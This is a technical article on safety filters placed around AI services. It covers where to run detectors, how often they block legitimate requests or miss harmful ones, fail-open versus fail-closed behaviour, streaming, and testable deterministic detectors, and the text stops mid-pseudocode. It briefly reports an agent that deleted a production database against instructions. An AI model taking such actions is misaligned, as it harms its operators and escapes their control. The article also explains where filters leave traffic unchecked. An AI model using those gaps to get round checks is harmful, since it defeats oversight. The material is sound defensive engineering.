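# Safety filters at the boundary of AI services: placement, testable detectors and behaviour on failure

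## What a boundary filter does and how it can fail

A boundary filter is a check, separate from a language model's training, that inspects requests to the model or its responses and can block either. Vendors mostly sell these filters as "guardrails". A bank might use one to keep account numbers out of prompts, and a model developer might use one to stop requests for help with malware. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) observes that most closed models served through an API come with some built-in safety mechanism, such as input and output filters.

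### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy complains in the shop's chat window that the shop charged her twice, pastes in her full card number, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The shop's application sends the message to a gateway, a proxy through which all its calls to language models pass. TrueFoundry, a company that sells such a gateway, sets out the order of events in TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*. Filters that may rewrite text go first, and the model call waits for them; here the card number turns into a placeholder. Filters that only judge the text then run while the model is already working, and if one of them finds a violation the gateway cancels the call. Once the model has answered, another rewriting pass removes things like leaked passwords from the response, and a last check judges what remains. If that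 check fails, the customer never sees the answer, although the shop still pays for it. (When the response streams to the user piece by piece, TrueFoundry's output checks do not run at all.)

Chat needs only these two inspection points, before and after the model. For agents, which call outside tools on their own, Microsoft offers two more. One inspects the tool call the agent proposes to make, and the other inspects what the tool sends back.

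Filters work in much the same way at each point. A detector examines the content and returns a verdict or a score. For the pharmacy message, a self-harm detector might return 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, since the customer is asking about mixing drugs. The filter treats content as a violation if its score reaches a threshold, say 0.5. The operator's policy sets which categories of content matter, the threshold for each, and what should happen on a violation. The decision function, which is ordinary code even where the detector is a neural network, combines the detector's result with the policy and picks an action. The usual actions are to allow the content, redact part of it, block it or only log it. Anthropic adds a less common action for its model Claude Fable 5, handing the blocked request to a less capable model.

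Some detectors give the operator severity levels instead of a score. Microsoft's classifiers sort content into four levels (safe, low, medium, high), and customers choose the level at which filtering starts, separately for prompts and for responses. Starting at "low" is the strictest choice because it catches everything above "safe". By default, filtering starts at medium for text models and at low for image models. The scale is easy to get backwards, and Microsoft's own guardrails overview labels the low setting "Least restrictive" even though it correctly describes that setting as flagging low severity and above.

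Providers also report blocks to the client differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, while a blocked response includes a field giving the content filter as the reason for stopping. Anthropic returns status 200, the code for success, with "refusal" as the stop reason, so a developer who counts blocks by HTTP status alone will miss all of Anthropic's.

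### Filters and trained refusals

Developers also train models to decline certain requests. The model writes these refusals itself, so switching off the filter does not remove them. An Azure customer who had disabled the content filters still got apologetic refusals, which Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, attributed to the model, probably rightly. Filter blocks and model refusals can be hard to tell apart from outside the service. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both reach the client with the same stop reason and are distinguished by a category field that may be empty.

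The filter can greatly change a service without changing the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers kept the model from answering some of the questions, but its ability in science had not declined.

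Services run boundary filters alongside trained refusals partly because trained refusals miss some harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abuse. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for another layer to catch.

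A separate filter is also easier to change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The work it describes changed only the classifier, not Fable 5. A filter can also survive changes to the model that remove a trained refusal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning (further training by whoever has access to the model) removes controls inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can persist.

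The second layer may still add little. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares trained refusals with activation probes, small classifiers that read the served model's internal activations, at the same false-alarm rate. Overall the probes do no better, but the results vary by attack. When the harmful request was disguised as persuasion, the models' refusals caught only 4.7% and the best probe readings caught 26%. When the request was merely reworded, refusals caught 64.8% and most probe readings caught less. These differences make a modest case for running both. The comparison does not cover a separate classifier trained on its own data, which would plausibly share fewer of the model's blind spots.

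### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A detector that works perfectly well as software can still be wrong about the content, in two ways. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests or responses that the filter blocks. The miss rate is the share of content it should block but lets through. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) provides a rather extreme example. The test set held 125 attack prompts and 125 benign ones, and the smallest detector, with under a billion parameters and a threshold of 0.5, produced these counts:

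| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 12 | 113 | 125 |
| Benign prompts | 1 | 124 | 125 |

The filter is close to useless at that setting because its miss rate is 113/125, or 90.4%, even though its false-block rate is only 1/125, or 0.8%.

Yet the detector was not bad at telling attacks from benign prompts. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, was 0.933. The scores were in roughly the right order, and the threshold sat above nearly all of them. Write $s(x)$ for the score of content $x$ and $t$ for the threshold, and let the filter block whenever $s(x) \geq t$. Then

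$$\text{false-block rate}(t) = P(s(x) \geq t \mid x \text{ legitimate}), \qquad \text{miss rate}(t) = P(s(x) < t \mid x \text{ harmful}).$$

As $t$ falls, the first quantity rises or stays the same and the second falls or stays the same, so moving the threshold can never reduce both errors.

*VLMShield* (2026) reports figures for the trade-off between blocking benign inputs and missing attacks, using a detector for models that take images as well as text. Its scale runs the other way, so a higher threshold blocks more. At thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, the detector blocked under 1% of benign inputs and let through 5% to 10% of attacks. At 0.5, it blocked every attack in the test set and 3.7% of benign inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.6 and 0.7 therefore could not improve security on that test set, but it increased the false-block rate to between 10% and 16%.

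A better detector can in principle lower both rates at once, but this is hard in practice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a compact guard model, went through six rounds of added training data and one change of training objective. Repeatedly, the model either caught more harmful requests in disguised wording and blocked more harmless ones in disguised wording, or did less of both. Its pooled rates were 26.8% for false blocks and 15.6% for misses. The balance between the two errors varies widely across models. Among the 18 guard models in *TRACE* (2026), the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 blocked far too much, while others let through a lot of unsafe content.

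Published rates also need care because they depend on the sample. In the 250-prompt test above, every detector of four billion parameters or more blocked none of the 125 benign prompts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true false-block rate of up to 2.9%, which would mean 29,000 wrong blocks a day on a million legitimate requests. The kind of benign content matters at least as much. A seconds0 test, published on a personal page without peer review, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 before the August retuning. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%, but that average would be of little use to a biology teacher, because the classifier blocked all of the high-school biology questions and none of the mathematics questions.

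Harmful requests are also rare in most traffic, so even a filter with a low false-block rate can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter with a false-block rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% stops 90 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones, so more than nine blocks in ten are mistakes. Operators who want to lower the false-block rate themselves need to see the detector's scores, but François and colleagues point out that some commercial APIs return no probabilities, so developers cannot work out how the detector would behave at other thresholds.

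### When no verdict comes back

Everything so far assumes that the detector answers. Sometimes it does not, and the decision function then has neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" to act on. This third outcome is a detector error, meaning any case in which the detector returns no usable verdict. The main causes are these:

- Timeout. The detector does not answer in the time allowed. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineer's blog post, warns that teams often give the guard a fraction of the main model's capacity, so that in a traffic spike the guard saturates first.
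- Server error. The detector's host is unreachable, has run out of memory or returns an internal error.
- Rate limit. The service that hosts the detector throttles the calls, or the operator's quota runs out.
- Unreadable output. The detector answers, but the decision function cannot parse the answer, for example because a guard model returned malformed JSON.
- Input too long. The content exceeds what the detector or the buffer in front of it can hold.
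- Corrupt configuration. A bad deployment leaves the detector with a broken policy file or the wrong model version, and it cannot run.
- Uncaught exception. A bug in the detector, or in the code that calls it, stops the check halfway.

Most of these failures are more likely when the detector is a remote service, but they can still happen when everything runs locally. *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation of the AISIX gateway, describes content that the gateway cannot decode, such as a request body it cannot parse. Even a keyword filter cannot check that text, because it never receives it.

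When a detector malfunctions, a service that fails open lets the request or response through, and one that fails closed blocks it. If the pharmacy's input detector times out, failing open means the customer's message reaches the model unchecked, and failing closed means it is blocked even though no detector found anything wrong with it. This choice applies to every item on the list, and an operator may reasonably choose differently for different items.

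Azure's filtering system fails open, according to Microsoft's documentation. If the system is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with a success status. The only sign that the check did not happen is an error object in the response, which Microsoft advises developers to look for. Where operators can choose what happens on an error, that choice is separate from what happens on a violation. TrueFoundry's "Enforce" setting blocks on both, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the filter has an error, and "Audit" lets everything through and logs violations. In AISIX, a filter in monitor (log-only) mode lets violations pass, but by default the gateway still refuses a request body that it cannot read.

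Products differ in whether they fail open or closed by default. AISIX failed open until version 0.11.0 and has failed closed since, so a configuration file that omits the setting now has the opposite effect. penserai's gateway also fails closed by default, while according to an earlier version of TrueFoundry's documentation, requests continued when a guardrail service failed. One integration from Fiddler, another vendor, fails closed if the gateway cannot reach Fiddler's service but open if a check inside that service times out.

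Neither setting affects content that no detector receives. For example, AISIX runs no filter on uploaded files, so no check happens and no error is reported.

### What is on offer, and what engineers dispute

The filters on the market in 2025 and 2026 fall roughly into rule sets, guard models and provider-side filters. Rule sets are patterns and lists in code, such as a regular expression for card numbers or a blocklist of forbidden terms. Guard models are language models trained to classify content, such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* names Llama Guard 3 8B as the model behind its gateway's guardrails. Provider-side filters run at the company that serves the main model, such as Microsoft or Anthropic. Operators mix these types. Microsoft combines classifiers with blocklists in its default package, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*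 (2025) describes using a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn together with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. A product's label does not always show what runs underneath. For example, TrueFoundry's "built-in" content moderation calls OpenAI's moderation service, so it depends on that service being up.

Engineers building such a filter disagree about where to put it. A gateway can cover every application at once, an application has more information about its own users, and a model server is closest to the model. They also disagree about whether the detectors should be deterministic code, which always gives the same verdict for the same input, configuration and version, or learned classifiers, which can recognise harmful content that nobody has written a rule for. When a detector returns no verdict, some would block the traffic, others would let it through, and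 others would fall back on a reduced service, such as a backup detector or a weaker model.

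## Where to put the filter: gateway, application or model server

The online pharmacy could run its filter in the gateway that carries all its model calls, or in the chat application. If it hosted its own model, it could also build the filter into the server that runs the model. Each choice gives the filter different information and leaves different traffic unchecked.

### What each place offers

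A gateway lets one policy cover every model and every team. A company with twenty applications maintains one set of rules instead of twenty, and a new rule takes effect everywhere at once. In agentgateway, another gateway product, a single entry with a wildcard for the model name applies the same guardrail to all models. That entry also holds the model provider's API key, so the applications don't need a copy. An application that calls TrueFoundry's gateway can add filters to a single request through a header, but the filters set by central policy still run. Because a gateway needs only the text, it also works with models that the company does not host.

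The application has information that the text lacks. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller means one thing from a logged-in pharmacist and possibly another from an anonymous visitor at 3 a.m. This context matters more when the assistant has tools. "Cancel order 123" contains nothing harmful, but whether the shop should comply depends on whose order it is, which the application can look up. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents, uses an order-cancelling tool as its example of an action that needs approval, and recommends putting validation next to whichever tool has the side effect. A gateway can receive some of this context. According to Hadrian's *Guardrails*, the request that the Hadrian gateway sends to a custom filter has fields for a user ID and free-form context. But someone still has to fill in those fields and configure the central filter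 to handle what "pharmacist" or "order" means in each application.

A filter in the model server can use probes on the model's activations, which gives it more information than the text alone. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B that were 0.16% of the model's size. On the AEGIS 2.0 test set, their probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83.5%, against 77.3% for Llama Guard 3, which is roughly as large as the served model. The probes ran in under a millisecond, while generating a response took 50 to 500 ms. Khatri and colleagues also argue that a probe can stop a harmful response while the model is still writing it. This is plausible, but their experiments classify complete texts, use one model, and leave out the adversarial prompts in one of their three datasets.

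Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, objects that a probe works only with the model it was trained on, and that the model must first process the prompt. Chen, who proposes a competing standalone filter, puts the latency of probes at about 45 to 90 ms, including that processing. This figure and the earlier one can both be right, because the model has to process any prompt it answers, so the work is wasted only when the prompt is blocked. Access is a larger obstacle. Customers of a hosted model cannot read its activations, so only model providers and companies that run their own models can use probes.

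### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is a useful standard for comparing the three placements. It is one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were writing about files and memory on shared computers, where the check is whether a user has permission. A content filter's criterion is vaguer, but the principle also applies to it, because a filter can only stop what passes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to think about last.

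A gateway can fall short of this standard even though all calls go through it, as the documentation of API7's AISIX gateway shows. AISIX does not check uploaded files or requests to list, look up, delete or download them, whatever filters the operator has attached and whether those fail open or closed. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, the usage record for a file request leaves its guardrail fields empty and has no marker for the missing check. An operator who had set every filter to fail closed could therefore believe that nothing passes unchecked and find nothing in the logs to show otherwise. AISIX scans the request that starts a batch job, but the provider then does the work inside the batch without sending it back through the gateway. API7 advises screening uploaded content before it reaches the gateway, which in practice means in the application.

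Ordinary configuration changes can also open gaps, even when nobody changes the filter itself. Suppose the pharmacy attaches a keyword filter to model *m* and later adds *m* to a group *g* to spread the load. In AISIX, the filter still checks requests addressed to *m*, but not those addressed to *g*, even when the gateway passes them on to *m*. Similarly, a wildcard filter on all of one provider's models stops covering a model as soon as someone gives that model its own entry. Attaching the filter to the whole environment avoids both problems, but it would not help with traffic that a product never filters, such as speech and realtime requests in TrueFoundry's gateway.

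Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the rules may have changed since. AISIX offers such a design as an option. By default, it rescans the whole conversation with every request, so an old message that matches a rule keeps blocking the user long after the model has answered it. An operator can avoid this by setting the gateway to inspect only the latest turn, but the older messages still go to the model. If the pharmacy then adds a rule at noon, the gateway will never check a message from 11:55 against it, even though it may keep sending that message to the model all afternoon.

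Filters in applications fail the test more obviously, because every team has to remember to install one. Even a team that does may cover less than it thinks. In OpenAI's framework for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so in a chain of three the middle agent has neither. Checks attached to a tool cover more because they run every time an agent calls that tool, according to OpenAI's documentation.

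The model server comes closest to complete mediation for the model it runs. It computes every response from that model, so a check built into the computation covers batch jobs, model groups and forgotten test scripts. The check does not cover the output of other models or control what a tool does with this model's output.

Another of the eight principles, "least common mechanism", counts against the gateway. It recommends minimising the machinery that all users share and depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred a library that each user can replace to a shared procedure, so that a mistake in it need not harm everyone. A bad rule in a gateway blocks legitimate traffic in all twenty applications rather than just one. But users who can replace a safety filter can also leave it out, which is the failure complete mediation is meant to prevent. The sensible division is to put the rules that no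 team may opt out of in the gateway, and the rules that depend on a user's role or a particular tool in the application. A company that runs its own model can also add a probe, but it would be a poor substitute for either set of rules because probes have had little testing against adversarial prompts.

### Gateways run by someone else

So far the pharmacy has controlled its own gateway, but many developers buy access to models from commercial gateways, which resell several providers' models under one key and one bill. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten of these with a tool called GateScope. It sends 55 test questions in mathematics, science, recent events and geography. A classifier then uses features of the answer, such as its correctness and the length of its reasoning steps, to predict whether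 the advertised model wrote it.

On the official API, the classifier attributed 97% of GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. Of the nine gateways out of ten that offered GPT-5, four scored above 90%, but three scored 48%, 35% and 13%. GateScope also runs a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, later changes it, and near the end asks the model to recall it. At turn 24, the official GPT-4o passed this memory check in five runs out of five, while the model that one gateway sold as GPT-4o passed in one. The gateway may have substituted a cheaper model or dropped part of the conversation to save tokens.

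Lin and colleagues could observe only what a customer can, so they present these results as signals and do not claim to have established the cause. They did not test safety filters, but their results are still relevant to where a filter should go. If a gateway drops earlier messages after a filter has approved the full conversation, the model answers a shortened conversation that the filter did not check. If the gateway substitutes another model, the customer also loses the trained refusals of the model she chose. A customer who must buy through such a gateway should at least check the responses again in her own application.

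### Denying direct calls

A gateway also checks nothing when a developer calls the model provider directly, as people do for innocent reasons in scripts and prototypes. Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around the object, a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A gateway supplies the guard, but the operator has to build the wall:

1. Keep the provider's API keys in the gateway only, and give each application its own credential for the gateway. Revoke the old provider keys as well, because any forgotten copy still works.
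2. Set the firewall so that only the gateway can open connections to model providers. This also stops an employee on the company network who has a personal key.
3. If the company hosts a model, configure its server to refuse any connection that does not present the gateway's certificate.
4. Compare the provider's usage records with the gateway's log every month. Tokens that appear on the bill but not in the log came through some other route.

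Separate credentials also help to identify the source of every request reliably, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered a requirement of complete mediation. If all twenty applications shared one key, the key would not identify which of them had sent a blocked prompt. Attempting a direct call from an application's own machine is also a useful check after each network change, since the call should fail.

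When applications can reach the model only through the gateway, a gateway outage stops all of them. Engineers will want an emergency route around the gateway, and that route needs its own filter because complete mediation also applies during recovery and maintenance.

### Blocking, concurrent and after-the-fact checks

Operators choose where to put a filter, which determines what it can inspect, and whether the model call waits for the filter's verdict. Hadrian's gateway offers two modes for checking prompts. In blocking mode, it sends the prompt to the filter and calls the model only if the prompt passes. In concurrent mode, it sends the prompt to the filter and the model at once and, like TrueFoundry's gateway, cancels the model call if the filter finds a violation in time. If the model finishes first, Hadrian's gateway holds the answer until the verdict arrives or the filter's time limit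 runs out.

The service can also return the response immediately while the filter inspects a copy. A violation can still trigger an alert or an account suspension, but the user already has the text.

Khatri and colleagues give a formula for the time a user waits when both checks block. It adds up the prompt filter, the model, the response filter and a network delay for each filter:

$$L = T_{\text{prompt filter}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{response filter}} + 2\,T_{\text{network}}$$

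Suppose each filter takes 60 ms, the model takes 900 ms and the network adds 10 ms per filter. The user then waits

$$60 + 900 + 60 + 2 \times 10 = 1{,}040 \text{ ms}.$$

If the prompt check runs concurrently, only the slower of the two parallel branches counts. The response check still has to wait, because there is nothing to inspect until the model has answered:

$$\max(900,\; 60 + 10) + 60 + 10 = 970 \text{ ms}.$$

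The saving is 70 ms, or about 7%, which few users would notice. Filters can be much slower than this, though. Chen puts guard models that generate their verdict as text at roughly 200 to 600 ms. Here are the same sums with a 400 ms filter alongside:

| Timing of the checks | 60 ms filters | 400 ms filters |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocking | 1,040 ms | 1,720 ms |
| Prompt check concurrent, response check blocking | 970 ms | 1,310 ms |
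| Both after the fact | 900 ms | 900 ms |

With the slower filter, running the prompt check concurrently saves almost a quarter of the wait. The incentive to run checks concurrently is therefore strongest for the filters most likely to finish late. An activation probe that runs alongside generation avoids this problem, because the wait is then the longer of the model's time and the probe's, which is 900 ms here.

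A concurrent check relies on nothing irreversible happening before the verdict. If the model only writes text and the gateway holds that text until the verdict, a blocked prompt wastes one model call. The consequences are worse when the model can act. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can cancel orders, and it receives a message that the prompt filter would block. The filter normally returns a verdict in 70 ms, but today it is overloaded and takes two seconds. After 900 ms the model requests a cancellation, and the agent's code carries it out. When the verdict arrives 1.1 seconds later, the service can abandon the model call, but this does not restore the order.

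Whether this can happen depends on where the tools run. Hadrian's concurrent mode holds back the model's whole answer, including any tool request, so an application that runs its own tools has nothing to act on yet. The danger arises when the tools run as part of the work that started early, as when an agent framework starts the whole agent in parallel with the check, or a model provider runs tools on its own servers during the call. OpenAI therefore recommends blocking checks where the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel checks where speed matters more.

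TrueFoundry combines the two. Its gateway runs prompt checks concurrently but finishes a separate check on every tool call before the tool runs. This is a good arrangement, but the tool check examines only the call's arguments, and "cancel order 123" looks harmless whatever message led to it. The agent should therefore also wait for the result of the prompt check before its first action with a side effect. That result will usually have arrived long before then, so waiting rarely adds delay.

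### Streamed responses

Chat services usually display a response while the model is still writing it. Users then care less about the total time than about the wait for the first words, and a filter that needs the complete text gets in the way. Suppose a response runs to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) at 100 tokens per second and turns harmful at token 430. A check takes 70 ms, including the network, and the detector recognises the harm in the first chunk that contains it. Leaving aside the model's own start-up time, the options compare as follows:

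| Method | Wait for the first text | What the user has seen when the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the full response, then check | 10.07 s | Nothing |
| Check each 200-token chunk before releasing it | 2.07 s | Tokens 1 to 400, all harmless |
| Release tokens at once, check each 200-token chunk afterwards, stop on a violation | Almost none | About 607 tokens, of which the last 178 are harmful |

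Holding the full response is the safest choice and lets the detector judge it as a whole, but the customer sees an empty window for ten seconds. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, holds the full response unless the developer turns on streaming, according to NVIDIA's developer blog. AISIX holds a streamed response either in full or in smaller windows, depending on the type of filter. Filters with adjustable buffers have a default limit of 262,144 bytes, and AISIX blocks a response that exceeds it unless the operator chooses otherwise.

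Amazon's Bedrock service checks streamed responses in chunks by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway plug-in, notes that a smaller buffer allows quicker rejection but can mean more calls to the filter. In the example above, 50-token chunks would cut the wait for the first text to 0.57 seconds and raise the number of filter calls from 5 to 20. Small chunks also give the detector less context. A sentence may start in one chunk and turn harmful in the next, and a set of instructions may be dangerous only when complete. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes carrying 50 tokens over from the previous chunk to reduce the first problem. The detector can then read the whole sentence, although the user has already received the first half.

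Sending output before it is checked, and stopping if the filter finds a problem, displays text fastest but gives the weakest protection. AWS offers this as an asynchronous mode and warns that users may see inappropriate content until the scan completes. The mode cannot mask personal data, because the data is sent before the filter finds it. Microsoft offers a similar mode on Azure, but only to customers it has approved for modified content filters. In NVIDIA's toolkit, this is the default when a developer turns on streaming for checked output, because the stream_first setting sends each chunk to the client before the check runs.

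That default also affects NVIDIA's published speed figures. *Working with Streaming Output* reports a mean wait for the first token of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The streaming test had stream_first switched on, so the figures compare a response that the client receives unchecked with a fully checked one. Waiting for each verdict would slow the stream by an amount the test did not measure.

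After the filter stops a response, the chat window can delete the text already displayed, but the customer may have read or copied it. If the recipient is a program that acts on the text as it arrives, deleting it doesn't help. By default, Hadrian evaluates streamed output only after the stream ends. By then, the customer in the example would have seen all 1,000 tokens, even if the operator had set the filter's action to "block".

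A filter in the model server could in principle do better than any of these. At 100 tokens per second, there are 10 ms between tokens, so a probe that takes under a millisecond can judge each token before the server sends it. The response could then stop close to token 430 with no visible delay, provided the probe can recognise harm from an unfinished sentence, which Khatri and colleagues did not test.

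## The case for deterministic detectors in code

Many security engineers want a filter's detectors to be small pieces of ordinary code. If the pharmacy's filter blocks a customer's message, the pharmacy should be able to run the message again and get the same verdict, name the rule that produced it, and show a test that covers the rule.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, make this argument for "policy engines", which check each action an agent proposes against fixed rules. These rules set predictable hard limits and are "testable and auditable", while defences based on a model's judgement can fail unpredictably. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also recommends that designers focus more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system can do.

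*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. Baracaldo calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing compels the model to obey them. An access rule in code would have blocked the command regardless of how the agent arrived at it. The incident is good evidence against relying on prompts, but weaker evidence against trained classifiers, which run separately and don't depend on the agent's obedience.

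### What counts as deterministic

Put exactly, a detector is deterministic if the content $x$, the configuration $c$ and the version $v$ of its code fully determine the verdict:

$$\text{verdict} = f_v(x, c),$$

and nothing else may affect the result. The detector must not read the clock, call a network service or draw random numbers. It may take earlier messages into account only if the caller supplies them as part of $x$.

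Ordinary rules can break this definition by accident. Suppose the pharmacy's detector looks up each product in a list of banned products on a remote server, and the list is updated every hour. The same message can then pass at 9:55 and fail at 10:05, although nobody has changed the code. The pharmacy can fix this by downloading the list separately, numbering each copy and treating it as configuration. A rule that ignores expired cards has a similar problem because it needs today's date. The caller should pass the date in with the message, so that a test can use any date.

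According to *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection in German newspaper comments, OpenAI describes the outputs of its moderation service as nearly deterministic. Nearly deterministic outputs can still vary, so the service doesn't meet the definition. An engineer who reruns a disputed message and gets a different verdict can't tell whether someone changed the detector or the output varied without any change.

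A deterministic detector can still be wrong, and it repeats its errors when rerun on the same input. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying a security policy to the tools that agents use: logical rules, hand-written scoring code, and a language model that read the same facts. A typical logical rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. On 16 tools, half of them malicious, the logical rules reached 88% accuracy at best, with an F1 score of 0.86 for denials. Those figures are consistent with the rules letting in two malicious tools and denying no harmless ones.

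The second task was to authorise or refuse tool use in 20 scenarios, and all three methods, including the language model, got every scenario right. Performance fell substantially when Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then opening a network connection. Twenty scenarios are few, but the results suggest that accuracy depends more on having the right rules than on whether code or a model applies them. Code has the advantage that an engineer can find the faulty rule and test the correction.

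### A payment-card finder

The pharmacy wants to keep card numbers out of its prompts. Here is a first version of a detector for them:

```
function find_card(text):
    clean = text with full-width digits changed to 0-9, one for one
    for each longest match in clean of 13 to 19 digits,
            with at most one space or hyphen between digits:
        digits = match without its spaces and hyphens
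        if luhn_valid(digits):
            return CARD, "valid card checksum", position of match
    return NO_CARD, "no valid card checksum"
```

function luhn_valid(digits):
    total = 0
    for each digit d, counting positions from the right, starting at 1:
        if the position is even:
            d = 2 * d
            if d > 9: d = d - 9
        total = total + d
    return (total is a multiple of 10)
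```

The first step normalises the text by replacing full-width digits with ordinary ones. Chinese and Japanese keyboards can produce these digits, which look like ordinary digits but have different character codes. The standard Unicode normalisation NFKC would also convert them, but it turns "10²" into "102", which could misstate a dose. Replacing characters one for one also keeps their positions the same, so the gateway can later put a placeholder over the right part of the original message.

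The detector then looks for digit patterns of the right length and applies the Luhn checksum, which card numbers include to catch typing errors. For example, payment companies publish the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Counting from the right, the eight digits in odd positions add up to 8. The checksum doubles the digits in even positions, so the seven ones contribute 14 and the four contributes 8. The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes the checksum.

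Each unit test gives the detector one fixed input and compares the verdict with the expected one:

| Input | Expected verdict | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4111111111111111 | CARD | A valid number |
| 4111111111111112 | NO_CARD | One wrong digit |
| 4111 1111 1111 1111 | CARD | Spaces |
| 4111111111111111 | CARD | Full-width digits |
| Order 2026100700001234 | NO_CARD | An order number of card length |

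The order number fails the checksum because its total is 37. But about one digit string in ten passes by chance. Order number 2026100700001237, three orders later, passes, so the detector would report it as a card number. Checking the leading digits, which identify the card network, would prevent this error, since the major networks don't issue numbers beginning with 2026.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) includes a demonstration gateway whose card rule has no checksum and blocks any 16 digits in four groups of four, with or without separators. It would block all of the shop's order numbers in this format, about ten times as many as the Luhn version.

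### Tests that search for mistakes

The card finder passes all five unit tests but has a serious bug that a property-based test can find. In a property-based test, the tester states a rule that should hold for a whole class of inputs, and a library checks it against hundreds of random inputs instead of fixed examples. If an input breaks the rule, the library looks for a simpler one that fails in the same way.

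A useful property to test is that the detector finds any valid card number, with or without single spaces, in any surrounding text, as long as no other digit touches the number. The detector soon fails on text such as "4111 1111 1111 1111 12/28", where a customer has written the expiry date after the number. The longest match includes the month, so it has 18 digits and a checksum total of 34, and the detector reports no card. Customers often give the expiry date with the number, so the bug would matter in practice.

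The detector should consider whole groups of digits instead:

```
for each run of digit groups joined by single spaces or hyphens:
    for each sequence of neighbouring groups with 13 to 19 digits in total:
        if luhn_valid(digits of the sequence):
            return CARD, "valid card checksum", position of sequence
```

The detector now checks the first four groups of digits separately from the month and finds the card number. This correction makes false matches more likely, because each extra sequence it checks gives harmless digits another one-in-ten chance of passing the checksum.

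A property-based test would also improve Google's demonstration. Saboo and Dong print four unit tests for their gateway, and the printed code passes all four. One rule is supposed to stop refunds above an order's value of $149, but it blocks every order update that does not contain the text "149.00". The gateway would therefore block a $129 refund as exceeding the order limit, even though the agent's job includes deducting restocking fees. A test that tried random refunds up to $149 would expose this fault almost immediately.

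A detector can also give the right answer too slowly. Many regular-expression engines work by trial and error. If a pattern matches one or more groups of one or more digits, with no separator required between groups, then $n$ digits can be divided into groups in $2^{n-1}$ ways. When the rest of the pattern fails to match, the engine may try all of them, which is about 537 million attempts for 30 digits.

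The corrected card finder avoids this because its groups must have a space or hyphen between them, which leaves only one way to divide a run. From any starting group, at most seven sequences have between 13 and 19 digits, and together they contain at most

$$13 + 14 + 15 + 16 + 17 + 18 + 19 = 112$$

digits to add up. A message of 20,000 characters has at most 10,000 groups, so the worst case is 1.12 million small steps. The pattern is also simple enough for an engine such as RE2, which guarantees that matching time grows no faster than the length of the text.

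The time limits that engineers often add to slow patterns can make a detector nondeterministic, because the same message might get a verdict on an idle server and time out on a busy one. Engineers can keep the detector deterministic by limiting message length and using a pattern that cannot cause catastrophic backtracking. A time limit is still useful as a backstop, provided the rest of the filter is designed to handle a timeout.

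### Replacing the detector with a stub

The pharmacy can test the rest of its filter thoroughly even if the detector is a neural network on someone else's server. It needs to separate two jobs. A small wrapper calls the detector and turns whatever happens into either a score or an error. The decision function then picks the action:

```
function run(detector, text):
    try:
        s = detector.score(text)
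    on timeout:          return ERROR("timeout")
    on any exception:    return ERROR("exception")
    if not (0 <= s <= 1): return ERROR("unreadable")
    return SCORE(s)

function decide(result, policy):
    if result is an ERROR:            return policy.on_error
    if result.score >= policy.threshold: return policy.on_violation
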